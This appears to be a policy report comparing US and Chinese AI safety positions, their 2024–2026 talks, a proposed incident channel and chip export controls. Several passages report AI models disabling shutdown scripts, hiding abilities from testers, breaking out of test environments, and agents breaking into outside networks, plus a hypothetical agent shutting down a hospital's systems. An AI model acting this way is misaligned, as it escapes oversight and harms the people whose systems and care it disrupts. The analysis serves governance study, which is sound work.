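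The president's tone then softened. On 4 October, the *Washington Examiner* reported, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

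These remarks are partly consistent, because Trump objects to anything that might endanger the United States' lead and tolerates precautions that wouldn't. By that standard, he would accept a warning about a terrorist plot but not a limit on training new models. However, he moved from "hoax" to guardrails in two months and could move back as quickly, so Chinese officials would have little basis for estimating how much Washington fears an AI catastrophe.

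The vocabulary has changed too. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the administration avoids the word "safety", and that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute kept testing models under its new name, so the change is better evidence of how officials want to present the work than of whether they value it.

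Other departments have their own concerns. The Treasury handles the American side of the incident channel, yet Bessent has also campaigned for more American open-weight models. His department deals with Beijing mainly on trade and finance, which may compete with AI safety for attention. The State Department's arms control staff see AI partly as a tool. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary there, and Trump have both supported using AI to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. This suggests concern about biological weapons, though not specifically about AI's contribution to them.

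Congress has been more willing than the White House to allow AI regulation. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The vote is weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe, since many opponents of the moratorium were concerned about children's safety, artists' rights or states' powers. But it left states free to regulate AI, and the first US laws on catastrophic AI risk were state laws.

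### American tests and state laws

The US federal government learns about new models mainly through voluntary reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute that is now CAISI access to major models before release. The agreements give the government an early look at what a model can do, but no power to block its release. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the institute, a fraction of what a company spends to train one frontier model.

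Binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from California and New York. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes both laws. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how they test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

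These state laws cover most of the leading American developers, but they let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Beijing can also learn little from them about the federal government's priorities. The White House would perhaps prefer not to have them, since a December 2025 executive order directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues explain, however, that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

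One could argue that Washington takes these risks seriously because its work on them is specific. CAISI measures AI abilities that would matter in an attack, and the official who oversees the intelligence agencies now leads the president's task force. Quiet technical work may be a better guide to the government's priorities than a president's remarks to reporters. A government can also reasonably study the dangers before deciding which rules to write.

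A sceptic would reply that the federal effort is optional, cheap and easy to cancel. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, ending the requirement that developers report safety tests of their most powerful models. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models, which suggests that part of its job is to show that American ones are better. The summer's break-ins by American AI agents were serious enough to justify compulsory reviews, yet in November Trump still spoke against robust regulation.

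The sceptic is more convincing about loss of control than about misuse. The Action Plan and CAISI's tests show that the US government sees AI-assisted weapons and hacking as threats it must understand for itself. There is much less sign that the White House would give anything up to prevent an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

### What Beijing says

Xi has been more consistent. In April 2025, he told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, that China should establish systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. Chinese officials have repeated the formula since. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that it appears in the chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first Xi attended. In Washington that September, Xi said that AI "must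 be kept under human control".

Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, has given a similar warning. He called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning a large and visible danger that people ignore, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). He also compared safety to a car's brakes, which let the driver accelerate with confidence. Chinese officials usually present safety this way, as a condition of fast development, so their warnings don't imply that they would accept slower development.

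The party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) also call for the use of AI throughout the economy, while listing it with biology, nuclear technology and space among the fields in which China must strengthen its national security. The Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2025 that Beijing was increasingly treating AI as a source of economic growth and had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

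China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be right, but it is unclear from the list what kind of incident its drafters had in mind, and "AI security" in Chinese documents can also mean leaked data or forged videos. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI and explain how companies should prepare, respond and recover. They mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

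### Three versions of a framework

The clearest sign of change in Beijing is a document that officials have revised every year since 2024. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and leads AI regulation.

The second version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. It also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment considered this warning significant but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, since it amounted to better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

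TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems to get better scores. The last closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July. TC260 also wants work on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

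China's framework calls promoting innovation the first priority, but it also describes preventing risks as its starting point and ultimate goal. Its list of AI safety risks includes certain countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, which Washington would not count as a safety risk. A Chinese negotiator could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent and mean, among other things, that the United States should sell China more chips.

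The framework is also voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding AI laws since its rules on generative AI, and uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. A company that reads these updates carefully can guess where future rules might come from.

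### Experts close to the government

Much of what foreigners read about Chinese views of AI risk comes from research institutes and expert committees whose authority is easy to misjudge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write standards. In November 2025 it proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low priority" because it considered this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

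That ranking gives likelihood a lot of weight. A danger that is a hundred times less likely than another but would do a thousand times as much harm still has ten times the expected harm. CAICT was writing before the incidents of 2026, and it did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark three months later.

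CAICT was much more worried about hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high-risk and nine as medium-risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Researchers could already measure the hacking risk, but nobody had yet seen a lasting loss of control.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has even less official authority, although the CAC organises the conference. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the committee of experts that wrote the report, with contributors from CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. The committee says the report doesn't represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

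The committee considers crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems the most pressing problems because they already cause substantial harm. It puts catastrophic risks in a separate group whose causes and likelihood are uncertain. But it urges caution in research that could lead to superintelligence until there is adequate assurance of safety, which is more than either government has promised. The report leaves out military AI, where both governments would find restraint especially difficult.

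Such documents can influence regulators, but they may not reflect what leaders think. Concordia AI noticed that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions in 2025 barely mentioned AI, even though its experts had just warned of risks to human survival.

An organization's English name can give the wrong impression. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes, called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before safety.

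### What Chinese companies have to do

Chinese rules become less binding as the dangers they address become more severe:

| Document | Binding on companies? | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Yes | Political values, discrimination, individual rights, reliability |
| National standard for generative AI (2025) | Recommended, but sets criteria for the compulsory assessment | 31 risks in much the same areas |
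| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | No | Ten kinds of security incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Company safety commitments (2024 and 2025) | No | Testing before release, abuse in high-risk settings |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | A wide range, including loss of control and catastrophic risk |

Under the 2023 measures, a provider whose model could influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values". Later rules cover labels for AI-generated content, as well as AI companions, including a ban on AI partners for minors that Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes. All of these rules concern AI's effects on its users or on public opinion.

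Beijing has had chances to add catastrophic risks to the detailed rules. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 draft of TC260's safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. Nobody has publicly explained the removal. Officials knew of the danger, since TC260 warned about weapons of mass destruction in its voluntary framework. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security kept to current harms, and there appeared to be no rush to pass a general AI law.

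Voluntary promises have had limited effect. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, pledging to test their models before release. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025, but DeepSeek was not among its signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories to earlier international commitments, made at a summit in Seoul, had fulfilled them. Compliance among companies from other countries was uneven. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were.

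People in the industry seem to understand these incentives. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to the 2026 World AI Conference, reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. If regulators ask mainly about forbidden content, companies will test for that. Concordia AI's monitoring in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated.

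The case that Beijing is serious depends largely on how its policy has changed. In two years, loss of control went from a marginal topic in Chinese policy to one that appears in the leader's speeches and on the opening page of the country's main AI safety framework. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Beijing can also act quickly once it decides to, because it could add a test to an existing compulsory assessment. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

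The case against this view is that Chinese officials have had this power since 2023 and have used it mainly to control information. They have included catastrophic risks in nonbinding documents but not in the rules companies must obey. Chinese leaders may also find it useful to sound responsible while Washington sounds reckless, and nonbinding warnings let them do so without committing to much.

A change to China's compulsory assessment would help show how highly its government ranks these risks. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risk and "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. The nearest American equivalent would be to make CAISI's reviews compulsory. Either step would take time and money from a government's own companies, so it would be better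 evidence of that government's priorities than another speech.

### Where the two lists overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison of the two countries' concerns. They took 241 passages from 30 Chinese documents and 189 from 14 American ones. They left out international declarations to see what each side tells its own people, which is sensible because governments often sound more cooperative abroad.

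The grades measure similarity. An overlap is graded strong if most or all of the material agrees, moderate if there are also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence points to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
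| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; trial schemes |

The two risks on which the countries match most closely are a limited basis for joint management, because each country can make its own chatbots more reliable and open without the other's help. The dangers that cross borders mostly fall under dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity, where the match is only moderate.

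The two governments can also use the same term for a risk but mean different things by it. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, though American documents mention them more often. But hazardous chemicals were only one of more than 20 items in CAICT's safety tests, which classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A test for illegal content checks whether the model gives a forbidden answer, while an American uplift test measures whether the answer adds to what someone could already do. A model that repeats a textbook could fail the first test and pass the second, because the information was already available.

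The sample also has weaknesses. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents but only three of the 14 American ones. The American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%, and Biden's revoked order accounts for much of that. Two researchers graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed. Most importantly, a danger could count as a match even if each government mentioned it only once, at the bottom of a long list.

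In 2024, American documents discussed self-replication and escape from human control much more than Chinese ones did. By late 2026, China's president was speaking of human control of AI, while the American president dismissed fears of extinction. But California and New York laws require developers to plan for loss of control, and China's binding rules don't.

Both governments now probably rank hacking as the greatest of these dangers. TC260's latest framework has a separate section on it, CAICT has tested for it in detail, and CAISI makes it a focus of its work. But either government might still reject limits, because both also hack foreign targets, including each other. They are more likely to agree on keeping hacking abilities from criminals than on giving them up.

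Washington has had the more explicit policy on biological weapons, and Beijing has been catching up unevenly. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 warned of risks from applying AI to chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but its section on biology did not mention AI. Concordia AI suspects that Beijing wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had co-hosted, so the omission may not reveal much about its priorities.

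### Public opinion

Americans are much more wary of AI than Chinese people are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online surveys in China tend to reach people who are younger, better educated and more urban than average, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes. But the gap is too large for the sample alone to explain.

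In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The question combined safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking of their personal data. Slower development is also easier to support when a survey doesn't mention what China would do in the meantime.

American politicians therefore have more public support for AI rules than the White House's position suggests, but that support matters less if few people vote on the issue. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, and a public that mostly likes AI gives them little reason to slow it down. Both surveys predate the 2026 break-ins, the first AI incidents of this kind to make headlines around the world.

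## What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and the two presidents discussed it at three summits in 2026. These meetings have produced a principle about nuclear weapons, a promise of a warning line and several promises of further talks. None of this requires either government to change how its companies build or test AI.

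| Date and place | What happened | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official talks on AI | Nothing specific |
| November 2024, Lima | Joint position on nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of the decision to use them |
| May 2026, Beijing | Summit | A new dialogue |
| September 2026, New York | AI discussed at trade talks | Nothing specific |
| September 2026, Washington | Summit | A further exchange by or in November, and an incident channel |
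| November 2026, Shenzhen | Leaders' meeting | By American accounts, undefined "minimum guardrails" and a human role in military decisions |

### From Geneva to Beijing

A Chinese foreign ministry official chaired the Geneva meeting with one American from the State Department and another from the National Security Council, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The two sides came with different aims. US officials described such talks as part of "responsibly managing competition", according to China-US Focus, while the Chinese government's summary emphasised global governance, with the United Nations as the main channel. China also objected at the meeting to American restrictions on its AI industry, Global Times reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. Later in 2024, the governments agreed to hold a second round (Geopolitechs' *China and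 the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it had not taken place when President Biden left office.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on one principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it included no means of checking compliance. It also left open how much AI may influence that decision, since an officer with five minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is still formally in control.

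During the May 2026 Beijing summit, Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to America's lead in AI. The protocol addressed the danger on which the two countries' interests are closest, but the sentences on AI that they published in September don't mention it.

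China announced a new AI dialogue after the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the 2024 talks largely as a "cooperation pillar" to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is still true, Beijing gets much of what it wants just by holding the meetings, but Washington needs them to produce results.

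### The two texts of September 2026

The weekend before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York for trade talks. China's commerce ministry called their discussion of AI the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps keep AI on the agenda, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

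After the Washington summit, each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
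| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are so alike that officials probably drafted them together. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The difference in names is more awkward, because the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Bessent's later remarks make clear that Washington means current models too, although the American text, read literally, would cover only systems far beyond human ability and so exclude every incident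 so far.

Other statements revealed more disagreement than the texts did. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (PTI, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China had said in Geneva that it wanted dialogue to go in roughly that direction.

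Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Officials would need to decide in advance whether to use the AI channel or the military one for an AI accident that looked like an attack, since it might belong on either.

### Two agendas for November

On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Beijing Daily, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested that the reporter ask the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name.

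Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gave a fuller account of Chinese aims, citing someone involved in the negotiations. It listed three subjects for November: how to define a major risk and a serious loss of control; which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report; and how to give more countries a voice in AI governance.

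Bessent presented the American agenda at a dinner in New York on 10 November, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers his speech. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner and called for more cooperation in trade and technology, but the report by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) includes no specific AI proposals from him.

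| Bessent's agenda | What Beijing had confirmed by 20 November |
|---|---|
| A direct channel for warnings about serious incidents | Agreed in the September text |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Not in its September summary or its account of Shenzhen |
| Human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology | Xi's general call to keep AI under human control |

Warnings about incidents are the only item that appears in any detail on both sides' lists. Yuyuan Tantian's version was more demanding because it included consequences for failing to report, but Beijing is free to disown ideas the account suggests. Testing before release has some support in the Chinese press. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

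### Shenzhen and the missing session

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation on 19 November as the exchange. They may also have met separately, but neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor Bessent's account on his return mentions a session. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. The dialogue therefore has no confirmed results beyond what the leaders announced.

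Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The agreement he described therefore doesn't prohibit anything specific.

Treasury Secretary Bessent made a more substantial claim on 20 November. He said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first statement but probably not the second.

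Xinhua reported that Xi called at the meeting for AI to remain under human control, but it didn't mention military decisions. The Lima principle is much narrower, but both governments published it. The only source so far for the broader principle is an American official's description of a conversation, so a Chinese commander could not be expected to follow it.

### How an incident channel works

To start the process in an incident channel, a developer has to notice that a system is out of control and tell its own government. Officials then judge whether the incident is serious enough to report. If it is, a duty officer messages a known counterpart, who confirms receipt and passes the message to people who can act on it, such as the engineers defending the affected network. Each side then carries out steps agreed in advance.

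The United States and the Soviet Union had much of this in place by 1971. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon would also try to make it harmless.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found in mid-November that official statements about the US–China channel did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this privately, and they have good reason not to publish duty officers' names. But companies must know the threshold to tell which incidents their government needs to hear about.

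The American proposal to report national security threats would set a poor threshold, because it doesn't specify whose security counts. An American AI system that shuts down a Chinese power station threatens China's security much more than America's. A threshold based on observable facts would leave less room for argument. For example, the governments could agree to report any AI system acting outside its developer's control on a network that provides essential services in the other country.

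A communication line is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills and the agent reaches the internet by mistake. Looking for computing power, it enters the network of a large Chinese hospital group and shuts down programs that get in its way, including those that hold patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go to other hospitals. A milder incident has already happened in Australia. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June 2026. It found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

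Chinese investigators would see a skilled intruder working from American data centres. They might suspect a government, because criminals who disable a hospital usually demand a ransom and this intruder has not. Beijing could respond by disabling something in the United States, which Americans would see as an unprovoked attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

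A useful warning would identify the company, the time the agent escaped, the internet addresses and stolen passwords it was using, and the changes it had made. It would also report that the company had shut the agent down. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own records and lock out anything still running.

The warning would be evidence that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker who sent it would be giving up its own way into the network. It would not be proof, since an attacker would know the same details. Suppose Beijing initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects Washington to send such a warning after 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Receiving one would reduce Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to about 14%.

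With the same numbers, silence would raise the estimated probability that the incident was an attack to about 69%. This is a drawback of having a channel, because a government that doesn't use it looks guilty, even if it is silent only because its own company hasn't told it anything. OpenAI took weeks to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, but hospital patients could die within hours.

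Washington might also know and decide to say nothing. A warning would mean admitting responsibility, perhaps for deaths, and inviting demands for compensation. It would also reveal what an unreleased model can do. If American spies were already inside the same network, the Chinese engineers searching it for the agent might find them too.

A government is most tempted to stay silent about an intrusion when the victim seems unlikely to trace the intruder. If being found out later would do the government four times as much harm as owning up, it does better to keep quiet whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%. Two companies whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing, so a government might often judge the chance to be that low.

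Each government would be more willing to warn the other about an accident if the other had promised not to punish accidents that are reported promptly, especially if it had also agreed to check the evidence before retaliating. The penalties for failing to report that Yuyuan Tantian suggests would also help, but only for incidents that eventually come to light.

### Whether talks lead to more

Many advocates see modest talks as a first step. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and limits on releasing models should come only after the two sides have gradually built confidence, and that any talks on export controls should be separate. A Chinese expert quoted in *AI Safety in China* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects, such as exchanges on safety tests and joint or parallel exercises.

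The record since 2024 gives this view limited support. The agenda has become more specific, from a general exchange of views in Geneva to a channel with a defined purpose. It has also survived a change of American president, and the two countries' leaders now discuss it. Yet the two governments have repeatedly started over. They held their first official dialogue in 2024, announced a new one in May 2026, and said that September that they were establishing one.

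Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on the two militaries' talks on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, held under a 1998 agreement. It concludes that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The SI Dialogue doesn't yet meet the first two conditions, because it has no published schedule and its scope, "risks and benefits", could include almost anything. China suspended even the maritime talks in August 2022, over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they didn't resume for more than a year and a half. The suspension came at a time of high tension, when an AI accident would also be most dangerous.

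Sceptics fear that talks will let leaders claim progress without taking stronger measures. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen fit that concern, since he praised guardrails and opposed robust regulation on the same day. But there is little sign that either government would have accepted limits on its own AI industry without the talks. The greater risk is probably that a White House with a hotline to point to will feel less pressure to make American companies report incidents, even though the hotline depends on those reports.

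The channel is a better test of the governments' intentions than the dialogue, because it requires them to act. They could appoint duty officers, agree on a threshold and send each other a trial message without revealing anything about their models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. If they can't announce these steps by then, it would be hard to argue that the talks are leading to anything more ambitious.

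## Chip export controls as an obstacle

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that requires Chinese companies to get a licence before renting large numbers of advanced AI chips abroad. Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Advocates of joint management disagree about such export controls. Some think they make a serious agreement impossible, while others see them as the main reason Beijing might accept one. A third group thinks the two governments can fight over chips and still cooperate on safety.

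### What the United States restricts

The Biden administration introduced the main controls in October 2022, requiring exporters to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, then designed weaker chips for China within the limits, such as the H20. The US government has since changed those limits several times.

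| Date | American decision | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing, plus controls on some model weights | Tighter on paper, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers | Looser |
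| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences | Looser |
| May 2026 | Limits on Chinese companies' overseas units | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the H20 reversal. The H200 decision followed a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the US government takes 25% of the proceeds. Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, stayed off limits. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them despite US approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

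The November rule closes a gap in earlier rules, which restricted where chips could go but not who could use them remotely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials think chips leak to China through those countries.

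The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the chip export rule (BIS 2026). The Treasury also handles the American side of the US–China channel for AI incidents, so Chinese officials have to discuss AI accidents with a department that helped write the chip restrictions.

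### The gap in computing power

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is based on how much computing hardware the cooling equipment seen in satellite images could cool, and on which chips were probably inside, given Huawei's sales. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

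Production figures suggest that China has far fewer chips overall, so the difference between the two sites is probably not just a result of China spreading its chips more widely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million, each roughly seven times as powerful as a Huawei chip. They expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in total, and to stay around four years behind until 2030. Epoch AI, which published both estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

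Chinese companies also use chips that Huawei didn't make. The *South China Morning Post*, as cited by the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), estimated that China rents computing power abroad equivalent to a million H100s this year, about twelve times the computing power at Horinger, and expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei, China's best chip designer, would produce the equivalent of around 750,000 H100s in 2026 if every chip matched its flagship. The November rule therefore threatens a larger source of computing power than Huawei's output for the year.

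### Smuggling and Chinese countermeasures

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Horinger's four AI buildings can power about a fifth of that. If the estimate is roughly right, figures based on Huawei's chips alone make China look weaker than it is.

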